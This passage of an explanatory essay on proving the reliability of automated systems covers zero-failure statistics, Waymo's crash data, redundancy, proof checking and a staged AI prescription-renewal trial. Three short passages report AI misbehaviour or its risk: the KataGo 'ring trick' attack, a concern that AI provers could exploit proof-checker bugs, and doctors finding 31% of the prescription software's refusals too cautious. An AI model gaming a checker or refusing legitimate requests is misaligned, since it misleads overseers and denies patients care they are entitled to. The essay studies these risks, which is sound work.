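All of these calculations assume that the test includes the same kinds of cases as real use, in the same proportions. Suppose a program misreads one ordinary scan in 10,000, but one in 100 from an unusual type of scanner. If 1% of the test scans come from that scanner, the program misreads about one test scan in 5,000. In a hospital where 10% of scans come from it, the program misreads about one in 900, more than five times the rate in the test.

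Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding each site was and use that to convert a reliability figure from one site to the other.

### Tests that pass or fail together

The zero-failure rule also assumes that test results are independent of each other, given the failure rate. But a car that fails on one icy bend may fail on the next ten, and a thousand tests in good weather may all succeed because the weather is good.

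Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor doubts that tests are statistically independent. Their target was one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. If the assessor thinks there is even a 5% chance that the tests tend to succeed or fail together, a growing record of success first raises the assessor's worst-case confidence that the system meets the target, but eventually lowers that confidence toward zero.

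Comparing two explanations for a perfect record shows why. One is that the system is reliable. But if it fails once in 100,000 demands, ten times better than the target, it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. The other is that the tests are all too easy, or that the checking program can't recognize a failure. Even a bad system could then pass all million tests almost every time. The second explanation therefore becomes more likely as the perfect record gets longer.

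Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that confidence levels off instead of falling if the system might have no faults at all, since a faultless system can pass any number of tests. With a 70% prior chance of no faults and a 5% chance of linked tests, it would level off at about 93%. They also found that a few isolated failures among many successes can leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because the failures are evidence that the results aren't all linked.

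These worst cases give testers a good reason to check a suspiciously perfect record, for example by planting known errors to see whether the test detects them. They don't mean that success is generally bad news.

### Updates that reset the count

Test results apply to the version that the company tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how bad the new one might be. In some large, old systems, a fix was eventually as likely to make things worse as better.

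The strictest response is to restart the count of test miles after every software update. A fleet of 10,000 cars that needs six weeks to drive 275 million miles would then never finish if the company updated its software every two weeks.

Most updates change only part of a system, so discarding all the old evidence is often too strict. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it can count towards the new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior. The number of miles the new version must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

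| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is surprising, because the old version needed only 69 million miles starting from zero. The difference arises because the old version's calculation began with direct evidence that it was very safe. The calculation for the new version includes only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. Engineers should also include any direct evidence they have about the new version. In either case, a 1% doubt about an update adds millions of miles to the testing required, so a company that wants to keep using its existing evidence has a strong reason to make small changes that it can check thoroughly.

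Some researchers try to track the reliability of a changing system using more frequent events. Zheng and colleagues used "disengagements", in which a human driver takes over from the software, as a proxy for reliability. They planned tests using California records from December 2017 to November 2019. They used two models: the disengagement rate stays constant in one and changes as the software improves in the other.

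Disengagements are common enough to measure, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that a falling disengagement rate doesn't show that a car is getting safer. As software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements could also discourage its drivers from taking over. The trend is useful for planning tests but poor evidence about the rate of deaths.

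### A changing world

Driving conditions can change even if the software doesn't. A car tested in summer will encounter snow, and a company may expand into a city with different roads. Zhao and colleagues treat a new city like a software update, so the table above applies here too. If the assessor is only 80% sure that the new city is no more dangerous, the cars need to drive another 170 million miles there.

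The standard of comparison also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the US road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that matched the 1994 rate would have been 59% deadlier than human drivers in 2013. Partly for this reason, they recommend pilot programs and regulations with scheduled reviews, so that the requirements can change as evidence accumulates.

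### Opponents who adapt

An opponent breaks the assumptions most completely, because the opponent chooses the cases. Suppose a fraud filter wrongly approves one payment in a million. It would pass a test of 100,000 random payments about 90% of the time. But by the same zero-failure formula, an attacker who can try 3 million random payments has a 95% chance of finding one that gets through, and may then be able to use the same trick repeatedly. Attackers who search cleverly will need far fewer tries.

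After KataGo was patched, it won 1,000 straight games against the first attacker. By the zero-failure rule, this gives 95% confidence that it would lose to that attacker less than 0.3% of the time. But those wins were almost no evidence of how it would do against the next attacker, which used the ring trick.

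## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the only operator that has published enough data to compare its driverless cars with human drivers in detail. Other companies disclose too little for anyone to calculate their crash rates. On ordinary streets in the five areas Waymo reports on, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. There is not yet enough evidence on deaths to draw a firm conclusion.

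### Waymo's record

The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) released on September 24, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 80 | 437 |
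| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 183 | 1,024 |

The counts in the last two columns are approximate and are calculated from Waymo's percentages. There were only three serious crashes, so chance could affect the estimated reduction. If the human baseline is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

The results have also been stable. After about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% for the same three outcomes.

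The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by area.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
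| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's rate varies by less than a factor of two across areas, while the human baseline varies by more than a factor of three. So the size of the reduction in each area depends more on the human baseline than on Waymo's rate.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varied by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. Rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, showed the smallest improvement, with 88 instead of 169.

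In most rear-end crashes involving a robotaxi, another vehicle hits it from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all driverless operators and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so its totals include many that its software could hardly have prevented. In November 2026, for example, a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo. Three people went to the hospital, and the one with life-threatening injuries was reportedly the speeding driver, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

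Waymo's total for rear-end injury crashes is 48% lower than the human baseline. Its robotaxis are therefore unlikely to be causing a large increase in these crashes by braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

### How Waymo builds its human baseline

Nobody knows exactly how often human drivers crash, so Waymo has to estimate it. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They all worked for Waymo, but the company publishes its crash lists and mileage so that others can check the results.

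The researchers start with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven few freeway miles. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

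Waymo then corrects for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 100 injury crashes took place for every 68 in police records.

The last step reweights the human baseline to match where the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with 5.2, the rate human drivers would average on the same mix of roads. A fleet with 2.6 crashes per million miles would have a rate only 7% below the city average but 50% below the reweighted baseline. The second comparison is fairer if the estimates of local traffic are accurate.

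Several of these choices tilt the comparison, though not all in the same direction.

| Choice | Side it favors |
|---|---|
| No correction for unreported serious-injury and airbag crashes | Human drivers |
| Counting any alleged injury in a Waymo crash, even a minor one | Human drivers |
| Using a national correction for unreported injury crashes | Waymo, if people in its cities report more crashes than average |
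| Marking a serious crash as "unknown" until Waymo obtains the police report | Waymo |
| Including drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the baseline | Waymo, if the aim is to compare it with a careful driver |
| Making no adjustment for time of day | Human drivers, if Waymo does more of its driving at night |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from an 82% lower injury rate to a 74% lower one.

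The "unknown" category could matter more for serious crashes, because there are so few of them. If six more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo's count would triple from three to nine, and the reduction would fall from 95% to 84%.

Comparing Waymo with careful drivers is harder, because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. To match Waymo, careful drivers would have to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Newer cars don't explain much of the difference between Waymo and the average driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

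### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers. It excluded the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

Companies must report crashes of their automated cars to NHTSA, and until June 2025 the rules covered almost any contact. Three researchers read the description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same incident in an ordinary car. They ignored damage to expensive sensors and counted every "maybe" as a yes. Of 736 crashes from all companies, 159 qualified, including 64 that involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

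Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so it had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the confidence interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference.

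A weakness of this method is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Among the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report, 16% of the federal records mentioned police involvement. Jang, who used a language model to read the reports, also found that descriptions often omitted an injury or airbag deployment recorded elsewhere on the same form. If 16% of Waymo's 308 excluded driverless crashes were added to the count, its total would be about 113 crashes, or 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate. The study's method and human data are independent, but it also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

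### Why the two sets of figures differ

The 82% reduction is for crashes in which someone was hurt, while the 68% reduction is for all crashes worth reporting, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

Despite that agreement, the estimates for San Francisco differ widely. The institute found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, with a rough confidence interval of 4% to 58%, based on 25 Waymo crashes in 16 million miles. It estimated that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses a baseline of 6.71.

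The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. The institute used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs, because official mileage figures are available for it. Waymo drove mostly in the dense city during those years, and its baseline reflects that. The institute's choice therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses. The underlying data have problems too. Many California crash records had no coordinates, and the official mileage for the San Francisco area jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in reporting.

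Waymo's latest San Francisco rate, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is 47% lower than the institute's human rate of 1.27, which is itself much lower than Waymo's human baseline. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that people would often not report. The exact reduction in San Francisco is uncertain, but there is little doubt that Waymo's rate is lower.

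In Austin, the institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. But this was based on only two reportable crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there. Its injury rate in the city, 0.52 per million miles, is 63% below even the institute's human rate of 1.42.

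### Empty cars

Of the 64 Waymo crashes the institute counted, 31 involved an empty car, usually one on its way to a passenger or a depot. Those crashes couldn't have injured anyone in the Waymo.

Among the crashes in that comparison, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless cars had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. The calculation covers only the outcomes of crashes, not how often they happen, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears.

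Crashes that set off an airbag are a better check, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's reduction in these crashes is also 82%, so empty seats can't be the main reason for its low injury rate.

Whether empty miles should count depends on whose risk is being measured. An empty robotaxi is as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi would find the rate per mile with someone on board more useful. Neither Waymo nor official statistics provide that rate. Even if half of Waymo's miles were empty and all its injury crashes happened during the other half, its rate with passengers would be 1.34 injury crashes per million miles, 64% below the human baseline.

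### What is known about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. It says its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries.

At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2025. In January, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, was hit by another car and died. Waymo counts only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths through June 2026, so at most three could have been fatal, unless it is still waiting for a police report on another.

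A comparable human rate must count all vehicles in fatal crashes, regardless of fault, and exclude freeways. Counted this way, human drivers in Waymo's areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, according to Teoh and colleagues. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, higher than the national death rate of about 1.2, partly because one death can involve several vehicles.

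At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in the distance that Waymo has covered. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would be a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and a 15% chance of three or fewer. So the record leans in Waymo's favor but falls short of the usual standard of proof. (Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which Waymo has nearly reached, applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths.)

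The result also depends on whether 2.2 is the right rate. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that the rate in Memphis was 7.5 times the rate in Boston and weekend nights were 6.2 times as dangerous as weekday daytimes. If the right rate for Waymo's mix of streets and hours were 1.1, human drivers would have had three fatal crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's record would look ordinary.

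The uncertainty should shrink soon. Waymo reported in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. If it keeps up that pace for another year, human drivers would be expected to have 10 or 11 fatal crashes over the total distance Waymo's cars will have driven by then. Three or four fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars would be strong evidence that they are less deadly, as long as the estimated human rate is about right.

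### Faults that every car shares

Human drivers make mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so they are prone to correlated failures.

In the first months of the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district recorded 19 cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December to change the software. But the company had already installed an update in November, and the district reported more violations afterward. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

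On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff could handle requests from a few cars, but they couldn't keep up when hundreds needed help at once. Cars stopped in intersections and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

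In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Crash rates reveal little about such faults. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, although it has put children at risk. Averages also hide how failures cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in an intersection on any given day. Usually a few cars at most will stall. If a software fault instead stalls all 1,000 cars on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but on that day ambulances may be unable to get through. The confidence intervals for Waymo's crash rates assume that crashes are independent, so they don't allow for a bad update that affects the whole fleet.

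Shared software also has an advantage. Once Waymo finds a fix that works, it can install it in every car within days, whereas a human driver who learns to stop for school buses improves only their own driving. A fleet can therefore improve, or get worse, much faster than a population of human drivers. Waymo's published totals combine every software version it has used, so they show how its cars have performed over the years but not whether the latest update is safe.

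### What other companies disclose

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so their crash rates can't be known, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the institute's data. Its crash rate would be far below that of human drivers if it had driven 10 million miles, but more than twice the human rate if it had driven 1 million.

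Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In its crash reports to NHTSA that year, the company withheld the crash descriptions as confidential business information. The institute's researchers could not have applied their method to those crashes, because it depends on the descriptions. Tesla does publish the average distance between crashes for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, but that system requires a person behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when needed. The figures therefore measure the software and the person together and can't show how often the cars would crash with no one behind the wheel.

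Waymo's results don't apply to driverless cars in general. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, under the same state regulators as Waymo and on many of the same streets. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month, and NHTSA later penalized it for not fully reporting the crash.

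A combined figure for the two companies would have made Cruise look safer than it was. Pooled data still have this problem because Waymo dominates them. When Jang used a strict definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. The other companies' cars also seemed to rear-end other vehicles less often than human drivers, but the confidence interval was wide, and the result covers only one type of crash.

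Waymo's record is limited in the same way, because it comes from surface streets in five areas with little snow. Freeway crashes are less frequent per mile but happen at higher speeds. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides a separate human baseline for them. Until Waymo publishes a comparison with that baseline, its 82% reduction is little evidence of how safe its robotaxis are on freeways.

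## What other evidence can stand in for waiting for failures?

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver, which is still too few to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Most developers have far less experience to draw on. They can instead count near misses, stage dangerous situations, add a second system, check each output, or hand over decisions in stages. Each method reduces the testing needed by relying on an assumption, which also needs evidence.

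### Near misses and minor failures

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so evidence about them builds up quickly. The calculation is simple:

rate of severe failures = rate of near misses × share of near misses that turn severe

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, popularized this kind of reasoning in 1931. He concluded from accident records that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers have often treated his ratio as a law and expected that halving minor injuries would also halve deaths. That would happen only if minor and severe accidents had the same causes.

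An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in March 2005, after a tower overflowed with flammable liquid. A review panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly treated its improving injury rates as evidence that its refining processes were safe, but a low rate of slips and falls reveals little about whether a tower will overflow.

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of the method in driving. Human drivers in its areas have about 170 injury crashes for every fatal one. At that ratio, we would expect about one fatal crash alongside Waymo's 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about six over the same distance. At least two fatal crashes involved Waymo's cars. If the expected number were one, two or more would happen by chance about 26% of the time, so the human ratio may apply to Waymo as well. But Waymo's ratio could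 still be different, because in both crashes someone else ran into a Waymo or a line of stopped traffic. If the software mainly prevents crashes it would have caused itself, the remaining ones could be deadlier on average.

Near misses are better at revealing a fault than at measuring a failure rate. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents from all airlines. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how often incidents happen, but a single report can be enough to get a misleading chart corrected. Similarly, Waymo could fix the software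 that let its cars pass school buses illegally without knowing what share of those passes would injure a child.

### Simulated and staged dangers

A test car may drive for months before a child runs out from behind a parked car. Testers can create that situation thousands of times in a simulator, or stage it on a closed track with a dummy. They then have to correct the results for how much rarer the situation is on real roads.

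Suppose a company runs 12,000 simulated trips.

| Situation | Share of real trips | Simulated trips | Failures | Estimated failures per million real trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs into the road | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | About 99% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The software failed on 21 of 12,000 simulated trips, or 1,750 per million, but 20 of those failures came from a situation involving children that is rare on real roads. To correct for this, testers multiply each situation's failure rate by its share of real trips and add them up, which gives 12 failures per million trips. Random driving would have needed about 10 million trips to produce the 20 failures involving children.

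The estimate depends on accurate shares. If the company operates near schools and a child runs out on 1 trip in 1,000, that row contributes 20 failures per million instead of 2. The last row is a bigger problem. By the zero-failure rule, 10,000 failure-free trips rule out only rates above about 300 per million, so the true total could be more than 25 times the estimate. Oversampling known dangers doesn't reduce this uncertainty about everything else.

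Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that developers of driverless cars often skip the correction. Developers measure how many kinds of situation they have covered, but even full coverage doesn't show how often the car will crash. They also can't use coverage to decide when to stop testing, because the possible combinations of speeds, positions and weather are practically endless.

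Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make a car much safer either. In the example, a team that counted failures would start with the 20 involving children. Fixing the single braking failure would prevent five times as many failures on real roads, although the team might still put the children first because the harm is worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither staged scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test. Staged scenarios are good for finding faults, and they can also be used to estimate risk if the testers know how common each situation is.

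The simulator also has to be realistic. In 2021 Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence that the software avoids many fatal mistakes, if the simulated cars and sensors behave like real ones. But a set of human crashes can't include failures that only a driverless fleet would have, such as hundreds of cars waiting for remote help during a power cut.

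### A second system

Suppose two systems, or channels, each fail once in 1,000 decisions, and the combination fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, the combination fails once in a million decisions (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Redundancy of this kind would also reduce the testing needed. With a method from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), testers could replace the 3 million failure-free trials needed to show such a low failure rate with about 3,700 on each channel, as long as the channels are independent.

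It is often fair to assume that failures are independent when parts wear out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this assumption doesn't automatically carry over to mistakes in software design. Two programmers can make the same mistake. Copies of a hardware part can also fail together if people treat them all alike. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost power in all three engines near Miami because mechanics had left the oil seals out of each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely.

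Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

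Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Program 7, written in Virginia, failed on 71 cases. Programs 12 and 14, both written in California, also failed on those 71, so a vote among the three would have been no better than program 7 alone. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility.

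Voting still helped on average. The published counts are enough to calculate how often at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together.

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Majority vote of three programs, as measured | 37 |
| Majority vote of three programs, if failures were independent | 1 |

Voting among three versions cut failures by a factor of 19. But a company that had assumed that the versions failed independently would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Knight and Leveson warned that other programs might give different results, and they did not conclude that redundancy never works. Their versions had at most about 1,000 lines of code, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

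Neural networks have a similar problem. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on simple image-recognition tasks and varied their designs and training data. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of nearly 0.60. If two channels each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *r*, then:

chance that both fail = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each channel fails once in 1,000 decisions and their failures have a correlation of 0.60, both fail together about once in 1,700 decisions, so the second channel adds very little protection. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives one joint failure in 91,000 decisions, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent. The researchers could train networks to make unrelated errors, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks data from different sensors worked better, although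 their errors were still far from independent.

A second channel is most useful when there is a safe way to respond if the two disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned its signals red when two programs gave different results. The programs didn't both have to be right, as long as they weren't wrong in the same way. A hospital could similarly send a prescription to a pharmacist whenever two dosing programs disagreed, although the pharmacist can also make mistakes.

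AI has made writing several versions of a program much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the idea again. If the same AI model writes every version, its misunderstandings could appear in all of them. Programs from separate developers can also share weaknesses, since the ring trick that beat KataGo also beat Go programs from other teams.

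### Checking each answer

Sometimes a wrong answer is easy to recognize even though the right one is hard to find. Mathematical proofs are a clear example. In a language called Lean, a mathematician or an AI can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check whether each step follows from the ones before it.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day on four grounds:

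- experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement
- several separately written checkers accepted the proof

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records one set of these checks. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled, and one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

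None of this depends on how often the AI's proofs are right. If a checker never accepts a false proof, a program that gets 999 out of 1,000 proofs wrong is as safe to use as one that is nearly always right, although it wastes more computing time.

The prover's record matters again if the checker can make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts one in every million wrong proofs. If 99% of the proofs it receives are wrong, about one accepted proof in 10,000 will be wrong. If only 1% are wrong, about one accepted proof in 100 million will be wrong.

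*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that this concern became practical in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's own. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen any AI try this unprompted, but Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That formal proof relies on the standard axioms of set theory, a much smaller assumption than that millions of lines of AI-written argument are correct.

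Machine checking also works for some software. Lean's website describes how Amazon uses it for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The engineers prove that a model of the software is secure. Because the proof covers only the model, they then test whether the real code behaves the same way.

Most high-stakes decisions cannot be proved correct, because no one can write down precisely what makes them correct. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but a proof that a patient should receive a certain drug would need a complete and accurate description of the patient and the drug's effects, and the patient may have forgotten to mention an allergy. In a bail case, the right answer depends on what the defendant would do after release.

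Partial checks are still possible. The hypothetical dosing program B from earlier gave one patient in 100 a tenfold overdose while reporting full confidence. A rule that blocks any dose above a safe maximum could catch most of those errors, whatever caused them. The rule wouldn't show that the remaining doses were right, but it would limit the harm from a wrong one.

### Handing over in stages

Another approach is to delegate a little at a time and use the results to decide whether to delegate more. Aviation regulators did this with twin-engine airliners. American rules long kept most of these aircraft within 60 minutes' flight of an airport. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began allowing 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines with good records, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180.

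The 180-minute limit required an engine shutdown rate of about 0.02 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, if one engine stops, the other has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. That calculation again assumes the engines fail independently, so airlines also limit mechanics doing the same work on both engines at once.

In January 2026 Utah began a trial of staged handover in medicine, in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Patients choose from about 190 medicines and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The software checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine and pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, and it passes difficult cases to a doctor.

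The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Delegation in the strict sense starts in phase 2. Other accounts describe the design differently. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 reviews for each group of medicines rather than 250 in total, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase 2 will sample only 10% of cases.

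Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The software declined the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious.

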